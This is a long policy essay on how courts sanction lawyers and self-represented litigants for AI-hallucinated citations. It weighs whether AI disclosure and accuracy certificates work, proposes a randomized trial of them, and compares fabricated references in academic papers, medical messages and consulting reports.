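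Lawyers who promptly correct an error can avoid a penalty. In April 2026 a California magistrate judge declined to sanction a lawyer over an allegedly hallucinated citation because she had quickly corrected the brief and her firm had taken steps to prevent a repeat, according to Mealey's *Sanctions Imposed For Canceled Deposition But Not For Fake Case Citation* (2026). But an admission does not guarantee leniency. In *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court credited a court-appointed lawyer's prompt and candid response but still denied him payment for the appeal, removed him and referred him for possible discipline.

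False or evasive explanations more reliably lead to harsher sanctions. The Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and told her she would probably have received a lighter sanction if she had accepted responsibility. The Ninth Circuit attributed two immigration lawyers' six-month suspensions to a "repeated failure of candor." In Florida, Keefe was fined and referred to the bar for what Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* called "unapologetic" use of AI.

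Repeat offenders pay more, though often not much more. Raja Rajan, a Pennsylvania lawyer, had to pay $2,500 the first time. The second time, he had to pay $5,000 and take extra ethics classes, according to Law360's *Pa. Atty Sanctioned Over Bogus Citations* (2026). In *Coomer*, Kachouroff's second fine was $5,000, up from $3,000. If the first fine did not change a lawyer's habits, a few thousand dollars more may not either. Removing the lawyer from the case at least protects the people involved in it. In September 2026, a federal judge in Massachusetts removed a California lawyer who had relied on fictitious or inaccurate citations in three filings, and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 in costs (Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*).

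A good AI policy can protect a law firm and still count against a lawyer who ignores it. Manasco released Butler Snow partly because of its AI policy and counted Reeves's breach of that policy against him. In Philadelphia, Judge Mark Kearney ordered one lawyer to pay $4,000 to a legal nonprofit and another to share his firm's new policy with a local lawyers' group, according to Bloomberg Law's *Two More Lawyers Punished for AI Misuse, Including $4,000 Fine* (2026).

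Harm to the client seems to affect the size of fines less. *AI Hallucinated Case Citations Prompt Sanctions And Delay Class Action Settlement* (Maatman, Noelle and Underwood, 2026) describes a California case in which a lawyer cited fake cases while asking a judge to approve a wage settlement. The lawyer paid $250, but the judge also struck the request, so the workers had to wait longer for their settlement.

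### Clients and people without lawyers

Affable lost its case because of briefs that its lawyer, Feldman, wrote. Judge Failla relied on a Supreme Court decision that binds clients to what their lawyers do. Without that rule, the other side would have to keep paying to answer defective briefs for as long as the client kept the same lawyer.

The default judgment against Affable is hard to reconcile with Rule 11, which forbids fining a represented client for a bad legal argument. A default judgment can cost the client far more than a fine, yet none of Failla's five factors covers whether the client knew what was happening. She wrote that she had considered lesser sanctions but did not discuss removing Feldman and giving Affable time to replace him, as Manasco did for Dunn. Her opinion describes several warnings to Feldman and none sent directly to Affable. Judges could require lawyers to send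 the first order to show cause to their clients, who could then change lawyers before they lose the case.

Affable's remaining option is probably to sue Feldman for malpractice, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026) suggests. It would have to show that it would have done better with a competent lawyer, and then collect the money, which may be difficult given MacMull's trouble collecting his fees. Clients of a lawyer in Mobile may face the same problem. The Alabama Supreme Court threw out an appeal over the lawyer's AI-hallucinated citations, Berg reports in *Alabama Justices Toss Case Over Atty's AI-Hallucinated Briefs* (2026).

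Judges can often punish the lawyer and still decide the case on its merits. The Star's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000, ordered a three-hour course on AI and still granted part of the lawyer's motion. Charlotin is quoted there as saying that some lawyers still win despite hallucinations "because they were right on the merits." Penalizing the client is easier to justify when the client took part. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes a case in which a court fined a lawyer $5,000 for false citations, then fined the lawyer and the client, who had filed several motions himself, $2,500 each for a frivolous appeal.

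People who represent themselves have no lawyer to replace or sue. By Vaquill's count, they account for about 885 of the US entries in Charlotin's database, compared with 587 that involve a lawyer. Fines may also be harder on them than on a law firm, since $1,000 may be a month's rent for a tenant.

Some judges therefore start with milder measures. In Delaware's Court of Chancery, Daniel An admitted drafting a motion with AI but wrongly insisted he had confirmed all its citations, according to Morris James' *An v. Archblock, Inc* (2025). The judge denied the motion, and the court's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* required him to certify his use of AI. That seems a fair first response to someone who may not have known that chatbots invent cases. It is less fair to opponents, who may have to pay lawyers to expose the errors and have no realistic way to recover the money.

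### Penalties for the certificate itself

At least one lawyer, in *Wilson v. Kipp Texas*, has faced a penalty for failing to disclose AI use rather than for citing fake cases. But Judge Kinkeade relied on Rule 11 as well as the local disclosure rule, so the penalty was not purely for the missing disclosure.

In other confirmed examples, the missing or false statement came with false citations. None of the eleven filings in *Mattox* included the AI disclosure and certification that Robertson's guidelines required. Robertson found that the lawyers had violated them, but he based the sanctions on Rule 11 and set no separate amount for the omission. The undeclared AI use in *Hussein* and Nonnie Berg's false assurance to Judge Wang also accompanied invented cases.

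A missing disclosure can also go unpunished. *AI Sanction Cases Archive* describes a plaintiff who did not dispute that he had used AI and left out the disclosure a local rule required. The defendant asked the court to strike his motion, but the court only warned him about future violations, because he had no lawyer and had not been warned before.

Such rulings are hard to count. Charlotin's database collects decisions about hallucinated material, so it could omit a penalty for leaving the certificate off an otherwise accurate brief.

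Judges also require certificates as part of the penalty. The Ninth Circuit required the immigration lawyers' firm to certify its AI use and citation checks for two years, and the Tenth Circuit imposed a similar duty on Moore. Those sanctioned then know exactly what the court requires, so the court can much more easily punish a later violation as disobedience.

The federal rules give some protection to people who break a general requirement by honest mistake. They require actual notice of an individual judge's order, and they bar a court from taking away a party's rights for unintentionally breaking a local rule that concerns only the form of a document. A court that struck a brief over a forgotten certificate, leaving the party no time to file another, might therefore have trouble defending that decision on appeal.

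A knowingly false certificate deserves less protection. If a lawyer certified that a person had checked every citation when nobody had, and the citations all happened to be correct, a database search would not expose the lie. But if a former colleague reported it and the judge confirmed it, the lie could meet even the bad-faith standard that New York judges apply. The lawyer could argue that the brief misled nobody about the law, but Manasco gave the Alabama lawyers no credit for being right by luck.

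## Whether the requirements change what lawyers do

Disclosure and certification requirements could change how often lawyers disclose AI use, how carefully they check its output, how much they use it, and how many false citations they file. One of these can change without the others. A lawyer who stops using chatbots because she dislikes a judge's form will cite fewer invented cases, but she may check her citations no more carefully than before. Another lawyer may disclose every use of AI and still not read the cases she cites.

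No published study appears to compare false citations in courts that have these requirements with those in similar courts that don't. The available evidence consists of surveys, a large database of court decisions, and experiments on people doing other tasks.

### Disclosing, checking and using AI

The clearest figures on disclosure come from Canada's Federal Court, which counted three or four declarations in almost 28,000 cases in 2024. Judge Wang's requirement in Colorado probably gets better compliance, because every filing needs a certificate and she can see when one is missing. In Canada, a document without a declaration looks the same whether or not the filer used AI. But nobody seems to have published a count of how many Colorado certificates disclose AI use, or how many are true.

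A brief doesn't show whether a lawyer checked it, so most of the evidence comes from lawyers who were caught not checking. Liu and colleagues cite cases from New York, Kansas and New Mexico in which lawyers blamed a lack of time. A certificate doesn't give a lawyer more time, though it may persuade her to use some of the time she has for checking. Outside law, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a study of service workers who failed to check AI output mainly because the errors got no attention. If lawyers behave similarly, a certificate may do little unless someone sometimes checks whether it is true.

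Grossman predicted that lawyers who had to save every prompt would avoid using AI. Nationally, however, AI use is rising. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. Thomson Reuters reported that 40% of professionals who opposed using generative AI in their daily work gave accuracy as their main concern, and none of the other concerns it highlights involves court rules.

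These surveys do not refute Grossman, because a lawyer could use AI for nine judges, avoid it for the tenth, and still be counted as a user in a national survey. It would be better to survey lawyers on whether they had ever avoided AI because of a particular judge's rule, and what they did instead.

### What Charlotin's database counts

The best-known evidence on false citations is the database that Damien Charlotin started in 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it listed 2,334 cases by late November 2026. There were 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200, roughly half the third-quarter total.

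Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is generally not enough. The decision need not impose a penalty, so the database includes warnings. A false citation therefore appears only if somebody notices the error, a judge writes about it, and Charlotin learns of the decision.

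Each of these steps takes time. In *Coomer*, more than four months passed between the defective brief and the fines. Many decisions from the fall of 2026 must therefore concern briefs filed in the spring or summer.

Charlotin also adds some decisions long after their date. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave the total as 712 on December 29, 2025. If the quarterly figures for 2026 go by the date of the decision, subtracting them from 2,334 leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. In that case, Charlotin added about 230 older decisions after the year ended, increasing the total by a third. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 grew by the same proportion, it would reach about 500, and there would be no decline from the first quarter. A correction of that size would not erase the fall in the fourth quarter, but the newest quarter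 is also likely to be the least complete.

The first quarter now has 462 listed decisions, well above an earlier estimate. In Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* (May 2026), Charlotin described a plateau of 350 to 400 decisions a quarter.

Changes in how people search for decisions can also affect the count. Charlotin relies on referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction, but Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) notes that he has not openly documented the details. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes how a librarian there tracked these cases with a Westlaw alert. The alert stopped working when Westlaw changed the wording of its warning label, so the cases would have appeared to stop to anyone relying on it alone.

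### Why the count is not an error rate

Even a complete list of decisions would not show how often lawyers file false citations, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI or how many errors go unnoticed. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

AI use has grown quickly. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran an AI detector on federal civil complaints, and it flagged 10.5% of those from 2025 and 18% of those from early 2026. It flagged only one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, so false alarms explain little of the increase. If the number of bad filings had stayed constant while AI use grew by 70%, as it did between the two samples, the error rate per AI-assisted filing would have fallen by about 40%. Better models or more careful lawyers could cause such a fall.

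The mix of filers has changed too. Cohen-Sasson found that self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 6,423 federal civil cases a quarter after ChatGPT's release, up from 4,152 before. Cases filed through lawyers fell slightly. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) breaks down 1,345 incidents as of April 2026, of which 803 involved self-represented litigants and 509 involved lawyers. So total incidents could rise even if every lawyer became more careful.

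Vaquill counted four US entries involving a lawyer in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 up to October 12. By then, dozens of judges had issued orders on AI. Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persists despite standing orders, ethics opinions and training courses.

The problem has persisted despite the orders, but the number of bad filings might have been higher without them. Judges also tend to adopt requirements after seeing false citations. Wang issued hers after fining lawyers in two cases. A simple comparison between judges could therefore link certificates to more false citations even if the certificates prevented some.

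### Are better models reducing the errors?

Charlotin attributes the recent decline largely to better models and tools and calls hallucinations "mostly a technical issue." If he is right, courts may see fewer invented cases whatever their rules require.

The Princeton study by Liu and colleagues tested only the models that free ChatGPT users got by default from late 2023 to late 2025, a sensible choice for studying people without lawyers. Citation errors fell to 1.23% in mid-2024 and then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. This seems to contradict him, but the study left out paid models, legal research products and chatbots from other companies.

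OpenAI has since moved on to its GPT-6 models. In October 2026, Demir tested one of them, GPT-6 Luna, and newer models from Anthropic and Google. He asked them to choose what a cited case had decided, not to write a brief, so his results don't show how often they invent cases. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Princeton experiment with the current models.

The delay between filings and decisions may explain how both findings could be true. GPT-5.1 was the free default in late 2025, and some briefs written with it would have led to decisions in the first half of 2026, when Charlotin's count was highest. Decisions from the second half of the year are more likely to involve newer models. This is a guess, because most entries do not identify the tool. Vaquill found a named tool in 117 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers.

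A lower error rate per citation does not guarantee fewer briefs with false citations. Liu and colleagues found that newer models cite more cases per document, and that these cases are often less well known and so harder to check. If a chatbot writes a brief with 20 citations, and each independently has a 1.23% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is 1 − 0.9877²⁰, or about 22%. With 40 citations, it is 39%. At GPT-5.1's error rate, the 20-citation brief would have a 74% chance.

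In mid-2025, lawyers told Law360 that AI tools would be nearly free of hallucinations in six to 18 months. Eighteen months later, courts are still finding false citations, though perhaps fewer. Shawn Helms, a lawyer at McDermott Will & Emery, predicted that the tools would become so good that lawyers would stop checking them properly, and that this would be fine 99.9% of the time. The remaining errors could then be harder to catch, because a lawyer who has found nothing wrong in 50 briefs has little reason to check the next one.

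### Are subtler errors replacing invented cases?

The Fifth Circuit's remark about false quotes and Demir's count of misdescribed cases in Charlotin's database show that subtler errors are common, but not that they are becoming more common.

Misdescribed cases are not new. Charlotin records seven in *Mata*, along with ten fabrications and one false quotation. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, told Law360 that when she was on the bench, lawyers often cited cases that did not support their arguments, which she attributed to a longstanding habit of not reading cases thoroughly.

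There is still good reason to expect the errors to shift, because lawyers who move from general chatbots to legal research tools should get fewer wholly invented cases, but those tools still misread real ones. Demir cites an evaluation in which commercial legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models in a separate study. He also mentions an October 2026 ruling in which a filer admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

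A shift from invented cases to misdescribed ones would distort the trend in detected errors. Misdescribed cases are harder to spot, so if lawyers replaced 100 invented cases with 100 misdescribed ones, courts would probably catch fewer errors and Charlotin's count would fall, although the briefs would be no more accurate.

Charlotin already sorts errors into fabricated, misquoted and misrepresented authorities. A quarterly count of each category would help show whether the requirements change what lawyers do, especially if it separated lawyers from self-represented litigants. A stronger test would be to read the cases cited in a random sample of briefs from each year.

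If subtler errors are spreading, a certificate like the Tenth Circuit's becomes more useful than one like Wang's, because it also covers what the cases decided.

### Would a certificate deter a reckless lawyer?

The National Law Review article that proposed filing a folder of cited cases argues that disclosure requirements "are not working." It cites over 1,500 AI hallucinations that courts and opponents in the United States caught in three years, more than 650 of them in the first months of 2026. That total includes hallucinations from courts with no disclosure requirement, so it cannot show what effect the requirements had.

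The article's main argument, which does not depend on the numbers, is that a lawyer reckless enough to ignore Rule 11 will not be deterred by a second promise to do what the rule already requires. Grossman and colleagues make the same argument.

Suppose a brief has 30 citations and each takes five minutes to look up, or two and a half hours in all. If the lawyer values her time at $300 an hour, checking costs her $750. By Vaquill's count, the median payment is $3,000 among US entries that involve lawyers and record a payment. If she thinks she has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, her expected payment is $300, even if she is certain that the brief contains a fake citation. A lawyer who considered only these amounts would not check.

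Most lawyers also risk losing clients, their reputation and their license, so the real deterrent is larger. But a certificate adds to it only if it makes a lawyer more likely to be caught or increases the penalty. Disclosing AI use may lead an opponent to check the brief more closely, and a knowingly false certificate can help a judge find bad faith. The article's claim that certificates leave incentives unchanged is therefore slightly too strong, though a lawyer willing to sign anything will probably not consider these risks.

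Some people do not respond even to direct warnings. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who promised in a filing not to cite made-up cases again and then cited nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence."

The argument is weaker for lawyers who are careless but not reckless. Neither Amarsingh, in the Tenth Circuit, nor Howie, in *Mattox*, seems to have weighed the penalty against the work of checking citations, so having to state on a form whether anyone had checked every one might have reminded them to do it. By late 2026 fewer lawyers can be unaware that chatbots invent cases, but a lawyer who knows this can still forget to check when a deadline is close.

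Experiments on warnings give this idea modest support. Scientific American reports a study in which Boston University researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarizes academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex math. Students warned about sources were significantly more likely to verify ChatGPT's summaries, but the warning about math had no significant effect. Some students said they trusted ChatGPT with math, and some said the time limit had stopped them from checking.

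The study did not involve lawyers, but a warning might likewise get them to check one thing and not another. A certificate that mentions only whether cases exist may not get them to check quotations. In another experiment the magazine describes, researchers at the Wharton School gave people immediate feedback on each answer and paid them for correct ones. Both measures made people less likely to accept wrong answers from an AI, but neither eliminated the problem. A lawyer who signs a certificate gets no feedback unless somebody later checks the brief.

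### What experiments on honesty pledges add

Psychologists have tested a related idea, that people behave more honestly after signing a promise. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) reported that people were more honest on forms they signed at the top than on those signed at the bottom. Two of the experiments were in a laboratory, and the third used mileage reports from a car insurer's customers.

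Later work discredited the finding that signing at the beginning makes people more honest. In 2020 the same researchers and two new colleagues repeated one of the laboratory experiments with 1,235 people and found no effect, which they reported in *Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty*. In 2021 outside analysts showed that the insurance data were fabricated, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper. Courts therefore have no good reason to think that moving a certificate from the last page to the first will make lawyers more honest.

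A trial of more than 600,000 taxpayers in Guatemala came closer to what courts do. Kettle, Hernandez and colleagues (*Failure to CAPTCHA Attention*, 2017) showed messages to taxpayers in a pop-up window just before they filed their returns online. One message was an honesty declaration. None of the messages changed the average amount of tax declared.

In *Effectiveness of Ex Ante Honesty Oaths in Reducing Dishonesty Depends on Content*, Zickfeld and colleagues (2024) asked more than 21,000 people in Britain and the United States to play a game in which they could earn money by evading a tax. Most participants first took one of 21 oaths, while a comparison group took none. Ten of the oaths raised tax compliance by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the most effective nearly halved evasion. The other 11 had no clear effect.

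These results apply to only part of what a certificate does. A person who understates her income knows the truth and decides whether to tell it. A careless lawyer does not know that her citation is false, so making her more honest would not help; she needs to look up the case. But she does know whether she looked it up. A well-worded certificate might make her reluctant to lie about that, and looking up the case is the easiest way to avoid lying.

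A certificate may work better if it names specific actions. A lawyer is less likely to sign "I opened and read each cited case" falsely without noticing than "this filing complies with all applicable rules." Judge Broderick's form goes further and asks the signer to describe the verification. Timing probably matters too, since a certificate signed at the start of a case, like Judge Starr's, is a poor reminder when lawyers write a brief months later.

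Another difference is that the players in the tax game took an oath once, in a ten-minute experiment, while a Denver lawyer may attach the same certificate to 50 filings a year. After a while, she or her assistant may copy it from the previous document without reading it, which the experiment could not measure.

### A fair test

Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) mentions a proposal by Oliver Roberts to require federal courts to report AI-related sanctions to their central administrative office. This would produce a more complete count of detected cases, but it would not reveal undetected errors or show what a certificate had prevented.

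Many federal courts assign new cases to judges at random, so the lawyers who appear before a judge with a certificate requirement should, on average, resemble those who appear before a colleague without one. This helps in testing whether the requirement changes what lawyers do. But a judge who adopts a requirement may also read briefs more closely or punish errors more severely, and lawyers may be more careful for those reasons.

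A court could solve this by drawing lots to decide which judges use which procedure for a year:

- The first group of judges would have no special AI requirement.
- The second group would send every filer a short warning that AI can invent and misdescribe cases.
- The third group would send the same warning and require an accuracy certification with every brief.

Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the signature adds anything to the warning, which critics and defenders of certificates disagree about most. A fourth group could test a disclosure requirement.

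Reviewers would then check the citations in a random sample of briefs from each group. Someone should remove the certificates first so that the reviewers do not know which group a brief came from. The sample should include briefs that lack a required certificate, because otherwise the third group would contain only the lawyers most willing to follow rules. Reviewers should also read some of the cited cases to learn whether lawyers had merely replaced invented cases with misdescribed real ones. If they find a fake case, they should tell the judge before it can affect a ruling, whichever group the brief came from.

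Researchers could measure the other outcomes by anonymously surveying lawyers after each filing about whether they used AI, who checked the citations and how long the checking took. In a group with a disclosure requirement, they could estimate how many AI users complied by comparing the survey answers with the disclosures.

The main difficulty is that false citations are rare. Suppose 5 briefs in every 1,000 contain one, and a certificate would cut that to 2.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the court would need about 9,400 briefs in each group. The number comes from a standard formula:

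n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.005 and p₂ is 0.0025. The first two numbers reflect the chosen threshold and the 80% chance. The required sample size depends heavily on how common false citations are to begin with.

| Bad briefs per 1,000 without a certificate | With a certificate | Briefs needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 2,300 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 9,400 |
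| 1 | 0.5 | 47,000 |

For lawyers, the true rate may well be below 5. If lawyers filed new federal civil cases at the average pace Cohen-Sasson found, the 361 US entries involving lawyers in 2026 would amount to fewer than four per 1,000 of those cases. The federal figure is lower still because many entries came from state courts, and each case can produce several briefs. But courts may miss most of the errors. A pilot study of a few thousand briefs would give a better starting figure.

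These sample sizes also assume that every brief is independent, but briefs before the same judge tend to be alike, in part because they may come from the same local lawyers, who know the judge's habits. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of briefs per judge and ρ measures how similar those briefs are. With 200 briefs per judge and a ρ of just 0.005, the required sample roughly doubles to 18,700 briefs per group. That would take 94 judges in each group, so several courts would have to take part.

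Assigning the procedures to individual cases instead of judges would mostly avoid this problem, but a lawyer with one case in each group might start checking citations in both, which would make the certificate look less effective than it was. The same can happen when lawyers appear before several judges, though less often. Assigning whole districts would partly fix this, but the test would then need even more briefs.

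Checking the citations would take a lot of work but would be feasible. Two groups of 18,700 briefs, at 30 citations per brief, contain about 1.1 million citations. If a free database confirmed 90% of them automatically, people would have to look up the remaining 112,000 or so. At five minutes each, that is about 9,350 hours, or nearly five years of full-time work for one person. Reading the cases would take far longer, so the reviewers could do that only for a sample.

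Researchers could run a cheaper but less conclusive test in Florida. Miami-Dade, Palm Beach and several other areas had disclosure orders in early 2026, while other parts of the state did not. On June 15, the statewide accuracy clause replaced those orders. Researchers could sample briefs from before and after that date and compare the change in false citations in areas that lost an order with the change elsewhere. The new clause and better AI models affected the whole state, so they would not by themselves explain a difference. However, some of the orders lasted only a few months, and chief judges may have issued them because their courts already had more false citations.

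## What other professions could borrow

Four conditions make the court rules on false citations enforceable. A named person signs each filing and is responsible for it. The citations refer to public documents, so anyone can look them up. The other side usually gains by exposing a false citation. A judge can demand an explanation and impose a penalty. When the other side stays silent, as in *Hussein*, the judge has to check every citation alone.

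The table applies the four conditions to other kinds of document.

| Document | Named signer | Claims an outsider can look up | Someone with reason to check | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court brief | Yes | Citations | Usually the opponent | Judge |
| Journal article | Named authors | References | Unpaid reviewers, weakly | Editors |
| Automated message to a patient | No | Few | The patient, who may lack the knowledge | State licensing bodies |
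| Consulting report | Often only the firm | References, if the report is public | The client, if it wants to know | The client, through the contract |
| Company audit in Britain | Yes | Few without the auditor's files | The regulator's inspectors | Regulator |
| Sealed engineering drawing | Yes | Calculations and building-code rules | Permit reviewers and contractors | Licensing board |

### False references in academic papers

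Academic publishing is the closest match to the courts. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three archives of preprints, which researchers post before peer review, and from PubMed Central, a library of biomedical journal articles. Because typing errors and obscure sources also make some titles hard to find, the study measured how far the share of missing titles had risen above its level before chatbots spread. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references in the preprint archive arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% in SSRN, which covers social science and law. The study estimated 146,932 hallucinated citations for 2025, assuming the trend continued to the end of the year.

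Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led a second audit, which *The Lancet* published as a letter in May 2026. His team counted a reference as fabricated if its title was missing from four major databases, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. They found 4,046 such references in 2,810 biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with fabricated references rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

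Both audits show the steep rise beginning in mid-2024, but their estimates of its size differ. For late 2025, Topaz's figures imply about one fabricated reference in every 7,700 checked. Zhao's estimate for PubMed Central is about one in 370, some 20 times higher. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that Topaz's team verified only the 97.1 million references, out of 125.6 million, that had a permanent identifier. This may explain part of the gap, because an invented paper has no genuine identifier and many fakes may be among the references left out. Zhao's estimate could also include some errors unrelated to AI.

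*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), from *Nature*'s news team, gives a third estimate. A company's software ranked more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by risk, and journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They confirmed that 65 had at least one invalid reference, which would imply more than 110,000 affected publications among the roughly seven million from that year. Another 22 were false alarms.

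Most affected papers contain only a few false references among many real ones, according to Zhao and colleagues. An editor who looks only for obviously machine-made papers will therefore miss most of the affected ones.

### Who checks a reference list

Authors put their names on a paper, and anyone can search for the works they cite, but nobody in publishing has an opposing lawyer's motive to do so. Peer reviewers are usually unpaid and read for the argument. Researchers who are credited in a false reference are well placed to notice it. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist, noticed one when a Google Scholar alert showed him that a dentistry paper had cited him. He did not recognize the reference, which was a garbled version of one of his preprints. But false references often credit invented authors. When they credit real ones, they tend to name people who already have many citations and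 may never look at a new one.

Academic papers have no opposing party to check their references and, as one would expect, many fabricated ones get through. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references get past arXiv's moderators. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there.

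Editors can stop papers with fake references before publication. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, told *Nature* that she rejected a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 over fake references, and that she bars the authors from resubmitting the work. Springer Nature withdraws submissions that contain hallucinated references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may allow a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions. Editors do much less after publication. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers when Topaz's team did its audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*.

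### Journals ask for disclosure and rarely get it

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had an AI policy, nearly always one that required disclosure. He and Bu also examined the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 disclosed AI writing help. The disclosure rate rose to 0.43% in early 2025, but they estimate that at that point about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that disclosed it. AI use grew just as fast in journals with a policy as in those without.

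These figures probably overstate noncompliance, because He and Bu could not tell AI-written passages from light polishing, which some policies exempt, and did not know when each journal had adopted its policy. Still, smaller studies also find few disclosures. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* (Ans, Maggio and colleagues, 2026) found statements in 51 of 2,046 articles, and a few of those statements declared only that the authors had not used AI. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) reports that a detector flagged 23% of the abstracts submitted to the American Association for Cancer Research in 2024, yet fewer than a quarter of authors disclosed using AI.

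Disclosure is far more common at computer science conferences. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, found disclosures in 64% of papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and in 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, a conference on language technology. ICLR encouraged authors to include a separate section on AI use, and EMNLP let them disclose it in a submission checklist. Direct prompts like these, which Canada's Federal Court lacks, may explain the higher rates, or computer scientists may be more comfortable admitting that they use AI.

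More disclosure did not make the statements more useful. Authors mostly reported using AI to polish text, which the 109 researchers in Mohapatra and Pruthi's survey considered one of the uses least in need of disclosure. Authors rarely reported using it to generate synthetic data, which the researchers ranked as most in need of disclosure. In the survey, 71% expected authors to accept responsibility for AI-assisted work, but authors did so in only 23% of statements at the first conference and 2% at EMNLP. One statement appeared word for word in 95 unrelated submissions, and a detector flagged it as AI-generated.

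Disclosure did not keep false references out either. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) counts 154 EMNLP 2025 papers with apparently hallucinated citations, or 3.7% of the total. Nobody knows how many there would have been without the checklist.

### The arXiv ban

In May 2026 arXiv adopted a penalty closer to a court sanction. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced that authors would be banned for a year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. 404 Media reported that his examples included hallucinated references and chatbot remarks to the user left in the text. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept each new paper before the author can post it on arXiv.

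Like Judge Wang in *Lewis*, the moderators can act on a false reference without asking for a confession. The penalty also reaches more people than most court sanctions do. According to CERN Courier, arXiv typically holds all co-authors jointly responsible, though it treats teams of thousands differently. Tay, a university librarian in Singapore, points out that researchers had to learn of the ban from a thread on X because Dietterich did not announce it on a formal arXiv page.

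Enforcement is the ban's weak point. Gault (2026) reported that submissions have doubled in two years and that by October arXiv was limiting how many papers people could submit because its moderators could not keep up. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), experts on research integrity welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could police it at scale. Prior acceptance elsewhere is also a poor safeguard against false references, because many of them still appear in journals.

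A fixed one-year ban seems too rigid a penalty for a single bad reference. Judges usually hear an explanation first and can choose anything from a warning to dismissal. On arXiv, about a third of the authors whom Zhao's team linked to hallucinated references had no earlier publications. A year without preprints could keep a doctoral student from getting a job but would barely affect a professor with a long record. A better rule would give the authors two weeks to produce the cited work or explain the error, and ban only those who lie or repeat the error.

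### Medicine: a notice that helps the patient decide

California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, covers messages about a patient's health that clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices produce with generative AI. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human, unless a licensed provider reads and reviews the message first.

Like a lawyer's disclosure to a client, the notice is meant to help the patient decide how much to rely on a message, rather than to prevent errors. If she learns that no human has read the advice about her medication, she can call a nurse before taking it. The notice is useful even if every message is correct, so it does not need an opponent or a database of citations to expose errors.

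Copying the courts would add little to doctors' messages to patients. A message such as "your potassium is slightly low, so keep taking the tablets" cites nothing, so checking it requires the patient's record and medical training. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about clinical notes, which have no equivalent of a citation index. Certifying every message would also take time that doctors could spend reading the messages.

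The exemption for reviewed messages is sensible but hard to enforce, since a doctor can approve 40 drafts without reading them and without the patients knowing. Medicine could borrow record-keeping from the courts. A clinic could log who approved each message and how long they had it open, and have a second clinician check a random sample against the patients' records.

### Consulting and accounting: clients and inspectors

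In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to Australia's employment department on a system that automatically penalizes welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report cited works that did not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that Deloitte had used a generative AI tool. KPMG also had problems with AI errors in 2026.

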